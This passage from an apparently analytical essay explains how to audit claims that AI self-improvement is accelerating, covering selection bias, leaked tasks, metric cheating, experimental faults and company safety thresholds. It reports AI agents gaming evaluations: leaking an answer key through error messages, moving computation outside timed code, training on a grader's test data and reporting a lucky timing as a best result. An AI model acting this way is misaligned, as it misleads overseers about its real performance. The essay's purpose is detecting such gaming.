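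| Round | Measured gain with 600 tasks every round | Tasks used by the other team | Measured gain with fewer tasks each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.1 | 600 | 8.1 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 400 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 200 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 100 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 50 | 8.2 |

For the team that always uses 600 tasks, the bias cancels after the first round. The first gain is too large because nobody had picked the original agent from a group, so this lineage falsely appears to slow down. For the other team, the noise grows by a larger amount each round, so the lineage falsely appears to speed up from the second round on. A bias that grows by a steady amount inflates the later gains equally, so it doesn't make them accelerate. Doubling the number of candidates every round has roughly this effect, adding about 0.3 standard deviations each time.

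Selection bias shows up as a drop in a winner's score when the team tests it again. To remove the bias from its measurements, the team should rescore every winner on tasks that weren't used in selection. But rescoring can't undo the effect on the search. Srikanth and colleagues warn that in AIDE², a rewrite accepted by mistake becomes the agent that every later proposal edits. Their private selection score prevented some of these mistakes. About a quarter of the graded rewrites it rejected had beaten the current best agent on the scores that agents could see.

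An agent can also create selection bias on its own. Claude Mythos Preview did this in a session of about 160 extra experiments, most of which reran identical code. According to Anthropic, the model's notes listed a stable median time of about 7.58 microseconds for the program, but it recorded a time of 7.473 as "NEW BEST". That time was about two standard deviations below the median. If timings follow a bell curve, 100 reruns of the same program have a 90% chance of producing at least one result that low.

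The false improvement was only 1.4%, but an error that small matters when the real gains are also about 1%, as in the NanoGPT speedrun. Such errors could also grow from one generation to the next. If an early agent reports the best of 10 timings and a later one reports the best of 100, the later program will look about 0.7% faster even if the two are identical. Timing every program the same number of times and comparing medians corrects this.

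### Leaked and memorised tasks

Agents can sometimes get an answer without solving the task. The language model may have memorised it during training, or the test environment may reveal it. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that built a program designed to fail with error messages containing the answer key. The agent then read the messages and submitted the answers.

If every generation uses the same language model, memorised answers raise all the scores by similar amounts, so they have little effect on the gains between generations. Leaked answers distort the gains more when later agents become better at finding them. Suppose a pool of 200 tasks contains 20 with answers hidden in the error logs. If the first three generations find none of these answers, the fourth finds 5 and the fifth finds all 20, leakage could add up to 2.5 points to the fourth generation's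 gain and 7.5 to the fifth's.

Signs of leakage include correct answers with no working, solutions that match the reference word for word, and much better scores on old public tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty. The best check is to score the saved agents on new tasks written after the model's training data ends. In one of its experiments on automated research, Anthropic screened out problems that a model could solve by memorising its training data. It also tested programming methods on problems harder than those used to develop them.

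### Cheating on the metric

An agent cheats on a metric when it raises the score without doing the work the score is meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* analysed thousands of attempts to optimise code, using three AI models in five agent configurations. The score visible to the agent improved without any improvement on hidden tests in 26.4% of cases after 10 steps and 57.8% after 100, so the bias from cheating can grow during a run.

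A new model can also cheat in new ways. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview used two methods that the company had not seen in these tests before. In the code-speed test, it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program. In a forecasting test, it found the grader's test data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these trials. Including them would have inflated only the newest model's scores and made the last gain in the series look too large.

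Two sources give different cheating rates for AIDE², which shows why such figures need checking at source. According to Noqta's article on Weco's July announcement, the rate fell from 63% in the original agent to 34% in the final one, compared with 42% for the human-built agent. In their September paper, Srikanth and colleagues give 55%, 32% and 39% respectively. All six percentages correspond to whole numbers of the paper's 38 test cases, so the two versions differ by three cases for the original agent and one for each of the others. This might reflect a small change in scoring.

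The definition of cheating matters more than the discrepancy. Each agent wrote programs for graphics processors and saw only how fast they ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then used the programs to train real models. They counted a program as cheating if it was at least 2% faster in isolation but crashed in training or kept less than half of its speed-up. An agent that wrote a program in good faith could fail this test because it never saw the training code. The cheating rate is better understood as the share of speed-ups that didn't carry over to training.

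In the September figures, this happened in 21 cases for the original agent and 12 for the final one. That is reasonable evidence of a fall, although the cases may not all be independent. The human-built agent had 15, which is too close to 12 to show that the final agent was better. Noqta also lists a rule for discounting lucky scores as one of the agent's defences against cheating, but when Srikanth and colleagues replayed the held-out runs, the rule never changed which solution the agent chose.

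If cheating really declined along a lineage, ordinary scores would understate its later gains. Nobody can correct AIDE²'s grades for this, because the test for cheating used a kind of task that the grades didn't cover.

The clearest sign of cheating is a visible score that rises while a hidden one stays flat. Teams can check for cheating by testing the result in realistic use and reading the logs of the highest-scoring runs, as Anthropic's reviewers did for every trial with a maximum score. Asking agents to criticise their own work is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced cheating on GPU programs by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. It had no consistent effect on another benchmark and made cheating more common in some settings.

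### Faults in running and reporting an experiment

| Fault | How it imitates acceleration | Visible sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing budget or human help | Later rounds gain more because they use more | Spending or repair hours rise along with the gains | Repeat the later rounds on the original budget |
| Breakpoint or scale chosen after seeing the data | The team picks the choice that makes a chance bend look largest | No dated registration, and much smaller effects under other reasonable choices | Report all the reasonable choices, then test the chosen one on new generations |
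| Failed lineages dropped | The remaining lineages are those that happened to speed up | Gaps in the run numbers, or fewer lineages reported than started | Analyse every lineage that began |
| Base model swapped midway | A stronger model raises every later score | All the lineages jump on the same date, whatever round they have reached | Rerun an agent saved before the jump and see whether its score has changed |

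Dropping lineages can produce a significant result even when the true average trend is zero. Suppose a team runs 12 lineages whose trends follow a bell curve centred on zero, then discards the six with the lowest trends because they seem broken. The other six will typically have a t of about 3.3, well above the critical value of 2.57. The team may have acted in good faith, since a lineage that slows down can easily look broken.

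### What counts against acceleration

A test that finds no acceleration is evidence against acceleration only if the test was likely to detect it if it existed. Stronger evidence would include an equivalence test on held-out scores that rules out effects as large as the smallest effect of interest, or several new generations that score clearly below what the claim predicted.

Same-start comparisons can be evidence against recursion as the cause of the acceleration. Suppose the original improver adds 10 points to an unfamiliar agent, and repeated trials show that an improver from seven rounds later adds between 9.5 and 10.5 points to the same agent. The later improver is then at most 5% better. If the lineage's gains grew by 10% a round, they almost doubled over those seven rounds, and a better improver could explain very little of that growth. The agent itself might have become easier to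 improve, in which case the frozen-improver run should speed up too.

Rejecting the claim requires trials precise enough to rule out an advantage that matters. AIDE²'s ignition test ended in a near-tie, but three runs per improver were too few to rule out a real difference in either direction, so the verdict on whether the newer improver was better should be "undetermined".

### Auditing a claim from start to finish

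In a hypothetical case, a company announces that its coding agent's self-improvement is accelerating. It ran six lineages for six rounds each. The gain per round, measured in log-odds, rose by an average of 0.031 each round, with a standard error of 0.008. That increase is 3.9 standard errors above zero, so it is statistically significant.

The company claims that the rate of improvement per round is rising. Before the experiment, it registered a smallest effect of interest of 0.024, the trend if gains start at 0.20 and grow by 10% a round. An auditor finds that the company reported all six lineages it started, that the language model never changed, and that success rates stayed between 30% and 70%, where the choice of scale makes little difference.

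The auditor then finds that the announced scores come from the same tasks used to choose which successors to keep. On held-out tasks, the average trend is 0.005 with a standard error of 0.008, and the 95% interval runs from −0.016 to 0.026. So the trend is significant only on the selection tasks, perhaps because the agents overfitted to them or learned to cheat.

Another problem is that the company doubled the budget after the third round, according to the spending log. If the extra money added 0.05 to each of the last three gains, it would account for 0.013 of the held-out trend, which would otherwise have been about −0.008.

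The company's claim is unsupported, because selection on the same tasks could have produced the trend it announced. The held-out results narrowly reject growth of 10% a round, since their 90% interval runs from −0.011 to 0.021 and the registered smallest effect is 0.024. The larger budget should have made that growth easier to achieve, which strengthens the rejection. The evidence favours a constant or falling rate per round, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. If the company had registered a smallest effect of 0.020 instead, the held-out result would have been undetermined.

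The audit still supports the weaker claim that the agent improved, because its held-out scores rose in every round. The company did not compare generations from the same starting point, so it has not tested whether the agent also became better at making improvements.

The verdict could change if the company ran six new lineages on the original budget throughout and scored them on fresh held-out tasks. With the same standard error, a trend above 0.021 would be significant evidence of a rising rate. The company would have to publish this result alongside the first experiment, because reporting only the successful one would be another way of dropping failed lineages. It could instead restart each lineage from its saved third-round agent and repeat the last three rounds on the original budget. This would be cheaper because it takes half as many rounds, and it would help show whether the extra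 money had hidden a slowdown.

### False alarms and missed accelerations

Strict criteria prevent false claims, but they can delay the recognition of a real acceleration. Suppose a company's capability score has been rising by 15 points a year, and the rate doubles to 30. The company finishes a model every two months, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. An analyst knows the old rate exactly and estimates the new one only from models finished after the change, to avoid mistaking a single jump for a faster rate. A two-sided test at the 5% level would then have about an 80% chance of detecting the change after four models, or eight months. By then, the company would have gained 20 points, which would have taken 16 months at the old rate.

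A safety team could accept a higher risk of a false alarm. A one-sided test at the 20% level would reach about the same chance of detection two months sooner, after three models. But if nothing had changed, four independent tests a year would have a 59% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Repeated false alarms waste money and may lead people to ignore the next warning.

The right balance depends on the cost of each mistake. If p is the probability that progress is accelerating, preparing is worthwhile when

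p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed acceleration)

If missing a real acceleration would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, preparing is justified once the probability of acceleration exceeds 10%. A researcher could therefore say that acceleration hasn't been established and still recommend preparing for it. Easy, reversible steps, such as more frequent testing or tighter security, need less evidence than halting development.

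Companies already require less evidence for some dangers. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a new model under its safety framework. That statement requires much less evidence than showing that the model has those capabilities, and it puts the burden of proof on those who think the model is safe.

### Company thresholds

Three leading companies have written thresholds for AI-driven acceleration into their safety policies:

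| Company | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress in capabilities | Work towards the relevant goals in its safety roadmap |
| Google DeepMind | AI development has sped up substantially from historical rates through the use of AI | A recommended higher level of security, and a formal safety case before deployment |
| OpenAI | A model generation takes a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

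In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its threshold refers to doubling capability progress, not researchers' productivity. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could be read either way. The wording in force since July requires only that AI is a plausible cause of the doubling, which takes less evidence than a scientific claim. Meeting the threshold also has fairly mild consequences. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* presents its main list of thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company's own commitment at this threshold is to pursue the goals in its roadmap.

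Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gives no number for a substantial acceleration, so the company has to judge when it has reached the threshold, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

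OpenAI sets the highest bar. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines the "Critical" level of AI self-improvement as either a fivefold speedup in generational improvements, sustained for several months, or an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist. A model that reaches this level needs safeguards even while it is still in development. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold threshold comes too late. It estimates that if "several months" means six, about three years' worth of progress would occur before the trigger applied. It also objects that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement, so nobody can say exactly when the threshold has been met.

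The same essay proposes halting when an independent body finds that METR's 50% time horizon has reached two months. It estimates that models would reach this threshold in roughly two years if the horizon kept doubling about every 3.5 months. This threshold would be clearer, but a time horizon measures how capable models are, not how fast they are improving, and METR would need much longer tasks to apply the threshold.

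METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is 1.9 times its old rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A fivefold acceleration is therefore very unlikely, but whether the pace has doubled is undetermined, so the conclusion depends heavily on the threshold chosen. None of the three thresholds requires the rate to keep rising from one generation to the next. A company could cross Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's after a single lasting increase in pace.
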